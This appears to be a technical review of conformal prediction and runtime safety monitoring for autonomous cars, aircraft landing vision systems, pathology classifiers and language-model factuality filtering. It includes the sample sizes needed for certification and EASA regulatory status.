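The constant κ combines how much the car's controls change when the radius changes with how much pedestrians react to the controls. If the current radius is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5, the smallest radius that meets the condition is 1.2 metres. This is a reduction of 0.8 metres, and q plus κ times that reduction is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The next round can reduce the radius further.

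In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the radius of the predicted region settled at about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90% target. Ordinary calibration on pedestrians who did not react to the car gave a radius of 0.54, and coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each policy change without the extra margin also gave coverage near zero in the early rounds, though it recovered later. These failures were less dangerous than they sound, because the simulated pedestrian left the predicted region by moving away from the car. A pedestrian who left it by running forward might be in danger.

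The method requires engineers to know a safe starting radius and an upper bound on how strongly people react, and nobody has proven such a bound for real pedestrians. Engineers can estimate one from data, but the guarantee then depends on the estimate. In a second simulation, with drones, all the methods avoided collisions in every test run, including the methods without the extra margin. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions, so their behaviour changed little when the policy changed.

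### Thresholds that adapt during operation

Another approach makes no assumption about the data and corrects the threshold continuously. Let q(t) be a monitor's threshold at step t, and let alarm(t) be 1 if the score exceeds it and 0 otherwise. After each step, the monitor applies the update

q(t+1) = q(t) + η · (alarm(t) − α)

where η is a small step size. With an α of 0.1 and an η of 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet step lowers it by 0.005. The threshold therefore stays level when one step in ten triggers an alarm.

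The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, the intermediate thresholds cancel:

q(T+1) − q(1) = η · (number of alarms − αT)

Dividing both sides by ηT gives

alarm rate − α = (q(T+1) − q(1)) / (ηT)

If the threshold stays within a range of width D, the alarm rate over T steps differs from α by at most D/(ηT), where η is the step size of the threshold updates. With D = 5, η = 0.05 and T = 10,000, the difference is at most 5/500, or one percentage point. This bound holds even if the data are dependent, drifting or chosen by an adversary.

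Gibbs and Candès introduced the same idea for prediction sets in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. Their method lowers the error level after a set misses the true answer, which makes the next sets larger, and raises it slightly after each success. The guarantee there applies to long-run average coverage, and the system must receive the true answer after each step.

Updating an alarm threshold requires no labels, but the guarantee is weak as a result. It fixes the share of steps with an alarm at 10%, regardless of how much is wrong. Because this share is an average over time, the guarantee also permits long stretches of frequent alarms if periods with few alarms offset them.

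### Faults that an adapting threshold absorbs

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) calculates how many extra alarms a lasting fault produces when a monitor adjusts its own threshold. If a fault permanently raises every score by 1 normal standard deviation, the threshold has to rise by the same amount before the alarm rate can return to normal. Each extra alarm raises the threshold by 0.05 standard deviations, so the fault produces about 1/0.05 = 20 extra alarms in total, however long it lasts. After that, the monitor raises alarms on 10% of steps again, even though the fault is still present. The total was exactly 20 in each of 50 simulated runs.

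A slowly growing fault is harder to notice than a sudden one. If it raises the score by c at each step, the threshold must rise by c per step to keep up, which takes c/η extra alarms per step. A fault that grows by 0.001 per step raises the alarm rate from 10% to 12%, and the rate stays there no matter how large the fault becomes. In one simulation, a sudden fault of 4 standard deviations raised the recent alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual one that reached 8 standard deviations never raised it above 14%.

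Engineers can look for small increases in the alarm rate, but they need to know how much the rate normally varies. The update rule makes alarms more regular than independent events, because each alarm makes the next one less likely. Under normal conditions, the standard deviation of the alarm rate over 800 steps was 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.06 points for independent alarms. At the same measured false-alarm rate, a detector that used the correct standard deviation caught every fault that added 1.6 points to the alarm rate, while one that assumed independence caught 12% of them.

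Even the best detector cannot reliably detect some faults. Suppose changes in light can move a camera's score up or down by as much as 0.001 per frame, and the monitor must not treat this as a fault. If a fault raises the score by 0.002 per frame while the light lowers it by 0.001, the score rises by 0.001 per frame, exactly as it could from a change in light alone. Any rule that raises an alarm here would also raise one when there is no fault. Atarmla proves that a monitor that must tolerate any drift up to a certain speed cannot reliably detect faults that grow at up to twice that speed, however large they become.

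This worst-case result applies to a single stream of scores. If light rarely drifts in that direction for long, a monitor could detect the fault on average. A second sensor that light does not affect could also expose it.

Changing the step size η does not remove the problem. A smaller η gives more evidence of a fault, with 100 extra alarms instead of 20 at η = 0.01, but the monitor then takes longer to recover after a harmless change.

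### Adaptive monitors in simulation

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta et al., 2025) combines adaptive conformal prediction with retraining. The monitor forecasts a car's path for the next five steps and computes how close it will come to an obstacle. It raises an alarm if the predicted clearance is smaller than a margin for forecasting error. Five steps later the true clearance is known, so the monitor can update the margin without human labels. It also saves badly predicted cases, groups similar ones and trains a new forecaster for each group. This retraining, called incremental learning in the paper, leaves the old forecasters available for familiar conditions.

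One test of the monitor used a small simulated car in a corridor, with either 5 of its 21 laser beams missing or noise added. Another used a simulated race car among up to five other vehicles instead of one. The table gives the miss rate, followed by the share of alarms that were correct.

| Method | Missing beams | Noisy beams | More vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 52%, 100% | 21%, 97% | 18%, 71% |
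| Ordinary conformal margin | 44%, 85% | 10%, 79% | 10%, 67% |
| Robust conformal margin | 55%, 87% | 37%, 87% | 23%, 71% |
| Adaptive margin | 44%, 92% | 4%, 61% | 3%, 54% |
| Adaptive margin with retraining | 6%, 76% | 2%, 79% | 2%, 59% |

Robust conformal prediction failed because the shift was too large. The researchers had set it to tolerate total variation distances of 0.08 and 0.03, but the estimated distances were above 0.1, so no setting could have guaranteed 90% coverage.

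With missing beams, the adaptive margin kept its coverage within the proven bounds but still missed 44% of the dangerous situations. This is possible because coverage is averaged over all time steps, and most of them are safe. The average also takes time to settle, so with the step size Lin and colleagues used, the bound guarantees only 79.5% coverage over 200 steps, the length of the small car's longest run.

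Retraining made the largest difference in that test, but the researchers retrained the forecasters on data from the same altered conditions. A car in its first snowstorm would have no such data, only the adaptive margin. The monitor also receives the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, so the tests do not cover perception failures.

Adaptive conformal inference treats a near miss and a crash alike, because it only registers whether the error exceeded the margin. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, continue this line of work by making the correction larger when the consequences are worse. Each time the error exceeds the margin, the loss is

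loss = 1 + β · cost

where the cost runs from 0 for no violation of the safety limit to 1 for the worst possible one, and β sets how much severity counts. The average loss converges to α. It follows that violations occur on at most a share α of steps in the long run, and that their average cost is at most α/β. With an α of 0.1 and a β of 10, the average cost per step is at most 1% of the worst possible cost. These bounds require the controller to have an action available at every step that satisfies the safety margin. Emergency braking may not always qualify.

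Wu and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark in which a car must climb a hill and the goal rewards leaving the safe region. At an α of 0.1, the standard adaptive method violated the safety limit on 5.98% of steps and the cost-aware method on 1.53%. With the cost-aware method, the average cost was about four-fifths lower and task performance was about 7% worse.

Some of this gain comes from greater caution overall. At an α of 0.01, the standard method violated the limit on only 0.89% of steps, and it had a lower average cost and slightly better task performance than the cost-aware method at an α of 0.1. Comparing the two methods at equal task performance is therefore fairer than comparing them at equal α.

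### Betting against exchangeability

A monitor can try to detect a shift instead of adapting to it. A conformal test martingale is a running bet that the data are not exchangeable. Each new case gets a p-value from its rank among all the cases so far. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no strategy for betting on them has a positive expected profit.

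Suppose the monitor starts with a capital of 1, which it multiplies by 1.5 when a p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. Under exchangeability both outcomes are equally likely, so the expected capital stays at 1, and a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. If snow raises the scores so that 70% of p-values fall below 0.5, the capital grows by about 8% per case on average and reaches 100 after roughly 60 cases.

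Barber and colleagues mention that Vovk and others had already found that the same electricity data drifted in a way that violated exchangeability. Video is harder to monitor because frames from one drive depend on each other. A monitor that bets on single frames could raise an alarm when nothing has changed, so the bets would have to be on whole drives or on frames far apart.

If cases from after the change enter the comparison set, new cases soon look normal and the evidence of a change weakens. Using a fixed set from before the change avoids this, but Atarmla notes that it assumes every shift is abnormal. If the monitor has to tolerate some drift, the limit on detecting slow faults applies to these tests too.

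### Checking whether the assumption still holds

Any system that relies on a coverage guarantee needs to monitor whether the assumption behind it still holds. The most direct check is to label a random sample of operating cases and count how often the prediction sets contain the correct answer. With 100 labelled cases, a fall in coverage from 90% to 70% would be obvious, but a fall to 87% would not. The labels may also arrive long after the danger has arisen.

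Out-of-distribution scores are an obvious candidate because they need no labels and are available immediately. But as shown earlier, they often fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. They can also raise unnecessary alarms. Lin and colleagues changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in a simulation of a cart that balances a pole. In many settings, the controller kept the pole upright even though the cart's movements became very unlike those in training. A score computed only from inputs also cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and answers.

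These scores are better at detecting a general change than at judging a single case. The Mahalanobis score that barely separated dogs from known classes had an AUROC of 0.537. If all the images suddenly showed dogs, the average rank of their scores would rise from 0.5 to 0.537, and about 550 independent images would be enough to detect the rise at three standard deviations. If only 1% of the images showed dogs, the rise would be a hundredth as large, and detecting it would take about 5.5 million images. A weak score can be used to detect that a car has entered a different environment, but not that the object ahead is one the classifier has never seen. For such rare objects, the coverage guarantee depends on a heuristic monitor whose miss rate nobody has bounded.

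## Rare failures, certification and aircraft systems

Regulators expect the designers of a large passenger aircraft to show that any failure likely to destroy it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The guarantees described so far mostly allow errors in at least 1% of cases. In theory, an engineer can set a far lower error rate for a conformal method, but a rate ten times lower requires about ten times as much calibration data.

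### Two minimum sample sizes

Split conformal prediction has a finite threshold only if the threshold's position in the sorted list of n calibration scores is no higher than n. This requires (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to

n ≥ 1/α − 1

With its 50 unsafe runs, for example, the flight-test monitor described earlier cannot limit misses to less than about 2%.

This minimum gives a guarantee that averages over calibration sets. Certifying the error rate of one finished monitor takes more cases. If the true rate is α or higher, the probability that the monitor gets through n independent tests without an error is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. Engineers who accept a risk δ of certifying a monitor that isn't good enough need

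(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

With α and δ both at 0.1, this gives the 22 cases mentioned for the surgical monitor. For small α, the required number is close to ln(1/δ)/α. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so engineers need about 3/α tests without an error, where α is the error rate.

| Error level | Cases for a finite threshold | Clean tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
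| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | about 3 million |
| One in a billion | 999,999,999 | about 3 billion |

A single error during the tests raises the last figure from 3.0 billion to about 4.7 billion.

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to accumulate them. Counting video frames instead doesn't help. A landing camera running at 30 frames a second would record three billion frames in a little over three years, but thousands of them would show the same runway in the same light. As with the robots, the sensible unit is a whole run, in this case a landing.

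### An old problem in software testing

Software engineers faced this obstacle long before aircraft systems used neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that statistical testing of such software would take far too long. Models that extrapolate from the rate at which developers find and fix bugs did not solve the problem.

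In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no firm opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for a year without failing should give it roughly even odds of another failure-free year. To believe that it will run for 100,000 years, they would need very strong evidence from outside the test.

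The rank argument behind conformal prediction gives the same odds without assuming a prior belief. The threshold is set at the highest of n calibration scores and applied to the next n cases. If all 2n cases are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the highest of the 2n scores is equally likely to come from either group. The chance that at least one of the next n scores exceeds the threshold is therefore 50%.

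Certifiers of conventional aircraft software avoid the problem by examining how developers specified, reviewed and tested the code, without assigning it a failure probability. Much of this evidence is missing for a neural network.

### Small rates from larger ones

No single component has to reach one in a billion. In an invented landing system, a neural network finds the runway and works out the aircraft's position, a monitor checks the network, and a second check compares the position with a radio beam from the ground. An undetected error then has the probability

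P(wrong position) × P(monitor misses it) × P(radio check misses it)

where each factor applies to the cases left over from the previous one. If the network is dangerously wrong on one landing in 1,000, the monitor misses 1% of these errors and the radio check misses one in 10,000 of the rest, the product is one in a billion per landing.

Calibration can supply the middle factor, the monitor's miss rate. Certifying a 1% miss rate at 95% confidence takes 299 position errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. If one landing in 1,000 produces an error, collecting that many would take about 299,000 landings. Engineers would probably simulate most of the errors, so the result would depend on how closely the simulated errors resemble real ones. Even then, a 1% miss rate contributes only two of the nine factors of ten.

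The system also needs something safe to do after an alarm. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, certified controller takes over from the advanced one. For a landing, the backup can be a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the approach, climbs away and tries again. The network can be wrong fairly often, as long as the switch to the backup works. The strict limit on failure rate then applies to the switching logic and the backup, which engineers can build from conventional software and verify.

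The switching logic only works if it has its own source of information. If it reads the aircraft's position from the network it is supposed to check, a confident error will go undetected. False alarms also matter more in service than in a laboratory. At an airport with 500 landings a day, a false-alarm rate of 5% per landing would cause 25 needless go-arounds daily, each adding traffic and work for the crew.

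### When failures share a cause

Multiplying separately measured failure rates gives the rate of joint failure only if the failures are independent. Suppose two runway detectors each fail on one landing in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail on one landing in a million. But suppose low sun causes all the failures. It affects 1% of landings, and in low sun each detector fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each detector still has an overall failure rate of 1% × 10%, or one in 1,000. But both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of landings, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate calculated by multiplying their overall failure rates.

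In general, let p(x) and q(x) be the two failure probabilities under conditions x, and p and q their averages. If the failures are independent once the conditions are fixed, then

P(both fail) = pq + Cov(p(x), q(x))

The covariance is positive when the same conditions are hard for both components, as they probably are for two networks trained on the same images. If engineers don't know how the failures depend on each other, the second detector adds nothing to the argument, because they can claim only that both fail together at most as often as the more reliable one fails, which here is one landing in 1,000.

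Coverage guarantees have the same weakness because they are averages. A backup with 99% coverage over all landings could fail on every landing where the first system has already failed, if those landings make up less than 1% of the total.

Tests also cannot easily establish that two detectors fail independently. To show at 95% confidence that both fail together at most once in a million landings, engineers need about three million landings with both running and no joint failure. Butler and Finelli likewise argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs written by separate teams fail independently at the low failure rates aviation requires.

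Failure rates can sometimes be combined without assuming that the failures are independent. If a system needs every stage to work, its failure rate is at most the sum of the stages' failure rates, which is known as the union bound. Three stages that each fail on 1% of landings therefore cause a failure on at most 3%. The bound is never lower than any single stage's failure rate, so it can't show that the system is more reliable than its parts.

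When a common cause is known, it is better to exclude it. The aircraft can work out the sun's position from its clock, location and heading, so a simple rule could switch off the camera system in low sun. In the example, this would prevent every failure but make the system unavailable on 1% of landings. Restricting operation also makes exchangeability easier to defend, because engineers can collect calibration data from the conditions they allow. But such rules work only for hazards that someone has thought of and can measure.

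### Bounds for a network with its monitor

A more formal proposal for combining guarantees comes from *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. Its starting point is that existing methods for verifying and testing networks cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. Failures of a network are too easy to find for anyone to hope that it is free of them, but a network with a monitor might still be safe. The target is a statement of the form

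P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerated error rate and 1 − δ the confidence.

The proposed monitor stores the features that the network computed for known inputs, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. Each box represents either correct or wrong decisions, and the monitor accepts a new input if its features fall in a box of correct decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of wrong ones. Statistical tests then bound the error rate inside each box and how often future inputs will land in boxes the monitor can classify. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these bounds into one for the whole component to future work.

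Part of the combination is simple, because a limit that holds in every accepting box also holds over all accepted inputs, as with the branches of an uncertainty wrapper. To claim a 1% error rate at 95% confidence, engineers need 299 error-free images for a single box, or 757 in each box if the claim covers 100 boxes at once. These should be new images, because the network's results on the earlier images determined which boxes count as correct. The method could support a rate of 1% or 0.1%, but a rate of one in a billion would again require billions of images.

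The problem of common causes arises again when the analysis moves from the component to the whole system. According to Bensalem and colleagues, one overall error rate for the network is enough if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. If they are related, the analysis needs a bound for the particular input. Calibration data alone cannot supply a useful bound for every image, as the impossibility theorem on conditional coverage showed. Bensalem and colleagues instead propose examining how the network responds to small changes in the image, which requires assuming that nearly identical images have the same right answer.

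### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing requirements for machine learning for several years, but its first AI rules were still a proposal in September 2026. Since March 2024, applicants have used Issue 02 of an EASA concept paper as guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA says the paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance, but that applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. The agency can also refer to it when setting conditions for an individual certification project.

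The concept paper lists the uncertainties of machine learning among the main problems a framework has to address. *CoDANN II*, an earlier joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, had already addressed uncertainty estimation separately in the safety assessment, and did the same for out-of-distribution inputs and the classical filters that smooth a network's output.

In November 2025, EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents them as its response to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not responded to the comments (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

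EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The fallback then matters more, because a monitor cannot hand control to an absent pilot. Two developments are now overtaking the 2024 paper, but as of September no binding rule had replaced it.

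The clearest short account of what the agency wants to know is a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It suggests asking applicants about

- the boundaries within which the system is meant to operate, and what nobody should use it for;
- whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and how it connects to the safety assessment;
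- how they verified that the model performs well on new data and under disturbances;
- how they will detect falling performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

A coverage guarantee could help answer the question about new data. The stated operating boundaries would determine where the calibration data have to come from, and drift monitoring would test whether those data still represent current conditions. But these boundaries are hard to define. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that they are central to EASA's approach but that developers get no further guidance on how to define them.

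EASA also accepts that independent checking can reduce how much engineers must prove about an AI component. It says that an AI tool used inside an aviation organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This reasoning is similar to that behind a verified backup, although it concerns tools on the ground, not equipment in flight.

Industry is writing a more detailed standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee to write it in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*,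 now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

EASA's AI rules are not yet in force and the industry standard is unpublished, so no AI-specific aviation rule requires conformal prediction or accepts it as sufficient evidence. In its conference paper, EASA asks for evidence of performance but names no statistical method. A manufacturer could propose a conformal guarantee as part of its evidence, and the authority would have to judge it case by case. American certification is also unsettled. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to use and certify these systems with confidence.

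### Boxes that contain the whole runway

Two studies from 2025 show what such evidence might look like for a landing camera. Both use LARD, a public dataset of mostly synthetic images of runways seen from approaching aircraft. In the camera system, one network finds the runway and crops the image to it, another locates the runway's corners, and a calculation converts the corners into the aircraft's position and orientation, together called its pose.

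*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) studies the first stage. If the cut-out misses part of the runway, the next network may find fewer than three corners, which makes the pose estimate unreliable. Ordinary detectors are poor at avoiding this. Two standard ones scored 97% and 98% on a common measure of detection quality, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one well enough. When the box also had to contain the entire runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%.

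The remedy is to widen the boxes by a calibrated margin. For each side, the nonconformity score is how far the true runway extends beyond the predicted box. The researchers allowed a total error of 30%, split equally into 7.5% for each of the four sides. By the union bound, the widened box contains the whole runway at least 70% of the time, whether or not the errors on different sides are related.

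In the tests, 73.9% to 77.1% of the boxes contained the whole runway, depending on the detector and the kind of margin. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per side, which made the boxes 11% to 16% larger in linear size. Scores on the stricter quality measure rose to between 53% and 57%.

This is useful evidence about one stage, but a 30% error level is far too high for a landing system. A total error level of 0.1% would require 0.025% for each side of the box, and therefore at least 3,999 calibration images. Even the study's whole test set of 2,315 images could support a total error level no lower than 0.17%. Calibrating one combined score for all four sides, such as the largest overrun, would reduce the minimum for 0.1% to 999 images. The boxes would then probably have to be larger, because the threshold would depend on the worst errors in the data.

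The guarantee also applies only to runways that the detector has found. If it misses the runway or mistakes a road for it, there is no correct box to widen. As Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge, calibration images also have to match the conditions in use. Hundreds of images of the same few runways would provide little evidence about coverage on a new one.

The researchers also plotted how well each detector's original boxes overlapped the true ones, and found no clear correlation between the two detectors. This is weak support for using them as redundant channels, because both did well on nearly all the images and most of the variation was between good boxes and slightly better ones. The result doesn't establish whether the detectors fail together in rare conditions, which the low-sun example shows is important.

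### Corners that fit no possible position

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) addresses the later stages and adapts a check from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. A satellite receiver measures its distance to more satellites than it needs, and if the distances aren't consistent with a single position, at least one must be wrong.

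The runway version uses the known shape of the runway. For each corner, the network predicts a position in the image and a standard deviation for its error. The monitor then

1. finds the pose that best fits all the predicted corners;
2. calculates where the corners would appear in the image from that pose;
3. measures the differences from the predicted corners, each relative to its predicted standard deviation;
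4. adds up the squares and raises an alarm if the total, T, is too large.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and a pose has six numbers, so two coordinates' worth of information is left over for checking. If the errors follow the predicted normal distributions, T has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

P(T > t) = e^(−t/2)

A threshold of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a threshold of 23 gives one in 100,000.

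On 1,261 validation images, T closely followed the predicted distribution. The corner positions were off by less than a pixel on average. When the researchers simulated a fault that placed the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true location, the values of T were clearly separated from the normal ones. The system ran at 30 to 60 frames a second on a laptop.

The formula lets engineers calculate a threshold for any false-alarm rate without a huge sample because it assumes the shape of the distribution far beyond the data. Valentin and colleagues found the network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. If the true errors are 20% larger than predicted, T is 1.44 times as large. A threshold set for 1% false alarms then gives 4%, and one set for 1 in 100,000 gives about 1 in 3,000. A small error in the assumption therefore matters most at the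 low rates required for certification, where 1,261 images are too few to detect it.

The study doesn't report a miss rate, and it simulated only one kind and size of fault. The check can't detect some errors. The coordinates of four corners can be wrong in eight independent ways, and for small errors a change in the estimated pose can absorb six of them. If the network marked the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, they would fit a wrong pose perfectly and T would be close to zero. Valentin and colleagues point out that the check gets weaker as the errors of different corners become more correlated, and fails completely if they are perfectly correlated. Additional points, such as runway markings, would give the check more information, but it still wouldn't detect that the network had marked the wrong runway if both runways had the same markings.

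In a certification argument, the calibrated boxes would support a design claim that, within the stated operating conditions, at most a certain share of cut-outs lose part of a detected runway. This share can be included in the sum of failure rates for the three stages. The consistency check would instead support a claim about monitoring, because it can reject a faulty output during the approach without knowing the true position. It also depends on the first stage, since the researchers tested it on cut-outs they had made sure contained the whole runway.

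Engineers could combine the approaches by using T as a nonconformity score. With 999 normal landings, they could limit false alarms to 0.1% without assuming Gaussian distributions. To limit misses to 1%, they would need at least 99 landings on which the network had made dangerous errors, including errors that fit a wrong pose. If more than 1% of the dangerous errors fit a wrong pose, the monitor could keep misses to 1% only by raising an alarm on almost every landing.

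## Use in medicine and with language models

When there is time for review, a monitor can pass its difficult cases to a person, and the main drawback of a guarantee is the time people spend reviewing them. A pathologist can study a doubtful slide for as long as necessary, and a researcher can look up a doubtful citation the next day, whereas an alarm during an aircraft's approach leaves only seconds to act.

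### Two kinds of lung cancer

Most non-small-cell lung cancers are either adenocarcinomas or squamous cell carcinomas, and pathologists tell the two apart by examining stained tissue. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, describe TRUECAM, a wrapper for models that do this from scanned slides. It has three main parts:

- Changes to the network's layers keep images that look different far apart in its features, which should make unfamiliar tissue easier to detect.
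- A filter discards image tiles that don't help to separate the two subtypes, such as inflamed or dead tissue. In one version, it removed two-thirds of the training tiles.
- Split conformal prediction gives each patient a set of one or both subtypes. A set with both means that the case goes to a pathologist.

Only the conformal part has a coverage guarantee. The other two parts are heuristics that make the prediction sets smaller or help exclude slides the guarantee doesn't cover.

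The researchers calibrated on 100 patients and tested on 89, over 500 random splits for each of 20 trained models. An older network without the wrapper misclassified 14 of the 89 patients on average. With the wrapper and a 95% target, it misclassified fewer than four and deferred about 15. Judging by the reported accuracies, the first two parts alone reduced the errors to about nine, and deferral removed five or six more. The model would therefore have classified about two-thirds of the deferred patients correctly.

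The single-label rule, which was nearly useless for the camera, works reasonably well here because the model gives one answer for about 83% of patients. The error rate among those patients can be at most 0.05 / 0.83, or about 6%, and the measured rate was at most a little over 5%.

A stricter target leads to many more deferrals. At 99%, a version without the tile filter was wrong for 1.9% of the patients to whom it gave a single subtype, compared with about 12.5% when it had to answer for everyone. But the reported counts imply that it gave a single subtype to only about 38 of the 89 patients and deferred on more than half. With 100 calibration patients, a 99% target also sets the threshold at the highest calibration score, so one unusual patient determines it.

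Avoiding each error also takes many reviews when the model is already good. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* used 7,788 prostate biopsies from 1,192 men for training and biopsies from another 676 men for testing. For cancer diagnosis, conformal prediction reduced the errors from 14 to 1 in 794 predictions and flagged 175 predictions, or 22%, as unreliable. That is more than 13 reviews for each error avoided, compared with about three for TRUECAM at the 95% target. Both figures hold only if the pathologist gets the deferred cases right, which is doubtful if the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for experts, as with the disputed surgical videos.

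Deferral rates can also differ between groups of patients. At 90% coverage, TRUECAM reduced the gap in average set size between men and women by 52% on one dataset and 73% on another, compared with conformal prediction on the original network. Training included no fairness constraint, and the gap probably shrank because a more accurate model produces fewer large sets for all patients.

### Slides without cancer

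If a laboratory submits a slide of healthy tissue by mistake, neither subtype is correct, so every possible prediction set is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 218 slides of normal tissue from near tumours. When they mixed equal numbers of cancerous and normal slides, coverage fell to 47.7%, about half of 95%, as expected.

TRUECAM therefore screens slides before the conformal step. For the older network, the best screening score was a plain average of the tiles' highest softmax values, with an AUROC of 0.960, compared with 0.910 for the uncertainty estimate built for the purpose. The purpose-built estimate did better for two newer networks pretrained on large collections of pathology images, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993. The researchers used whichever score did best for each network, but a hospital could make that choice only if it already had examples of the unfamiliar slides.

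With the older network, a threshold that caught 98% of the normal slides brought coverage back to 93.1%, but it also rejected 13.1% of the cancerous ones. The screen is worthwhile when half the slides are normal, but much less so in a laboratory where only 1% are. Out of 1,000 slides there, it would reject about 10 normal slides and 130 cancerous ones, and average coverage would be about 94% even without it. The laboratory might still want the screen, because without it a few patients with healthy tissue would be given a cancer subtype, and these errors barely lower average coverage.

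Some normal slides get past any screen. To compensate, TRUECAM uses conformal risk control, which enlarges the prediction sets as more unfamiliar slides get through. Coverage stayed close to 95% at every mix of normal and cancerous slides in the tests, though TRUECAM deferred more often. Without either the screen or the risk control, coverage dropped substantially. The researchers acknowledge that a screening threshold chosen in tests may not work for other kinds of unexpected tissue, so in practice the guarantee depends partly on a heuristic monitor.

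### Moving to another hospital

Zhang and colleagues calibrated again on 100 patients from a second lung cancer dataset, which had not been used to train the network. A hospital that installs the model would have to do the same with its own patients. If many hospitals did so with a 95% target, the Beta distribution implies that about 44% of them would have true coverage below 95%, but only about 2% would have coverage below 90%. These figures are much better than those for the colon-tissue models calibrated on ten images.

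The researchers also trained and tested models on 3,123 slides from a hospital in Hong Kong. Wrapped versions of the newer networks outperformed the unwrapped ones in 15 of 16 comparisons on these slides. All the slides in the study came from existing collections. The study didn't measure how pathologists use or override the system's answers, or whether patients benefit. The researchers want prospective trials before anyone uses the system in routine care.

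They also suggest that pathologists label the deferred and rejected slides, so that the team can use them to improve the model and its error bounds. But these slides are harder than average and so not exchangeable with ordinary ones. Calibrating on them alone would loosen the threshold and cause needless deferrals. It would also miss the model's confident mistakes, because nobody reviews the slides that the model classified on its own. To find those mistakes, the hospital would have to send a random sample of the accepted slides to a pathologist.

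### Removing claims from an answer

A prediction set for lung cancer has at most two labels, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 fragments. A correct answer can take a huge number of forms, so a set that contained every plausible answer would be too long to read.

In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a way around this, called conformal factuality. The method removes claims until the rest are probably all true, instead of adding alternatives until the set probably includes the truth.

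1. Collect n answers from the language model, split each into separate claims, and have people mark the false ones.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example by checking how often the model repeats it when asked again.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none.
4. Compute a threshold from these n numbers with the usual split conformal rule.
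5. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores no higher than the threshold.

The remaining claims are all true if no false claim in the new answer scores above the threshold. By the rank argument, this happens with probability at least 1 − α when the answers are exchangeable.

In an invented example with 19 calibration answers and an α of 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest number, 0.80. A new answer has six claims with scores of 0.96, 0.91, 0.85, 0.74, 0.52 and 0.31, so the method keeps the first three and deletes the rest. If just two of the 19 calibration answers had contained a false claim with a score of 0.97, the threshold would have been 0.97 and the method would have deleted the whole answer. An empty answer counts as correct, just as a set with every label does in ordinary conformal prediction.

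How much text remains therefore depends on how often the model is confidently wrong. It also depends on the answer's length, because one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false and scoring above some threshold, about 10% of ten-claim answers will contain at least one such claim, compared with about 39% of 50-claim answers. Longer answers need a stricter threshold, which deletes a larger share of their claims.

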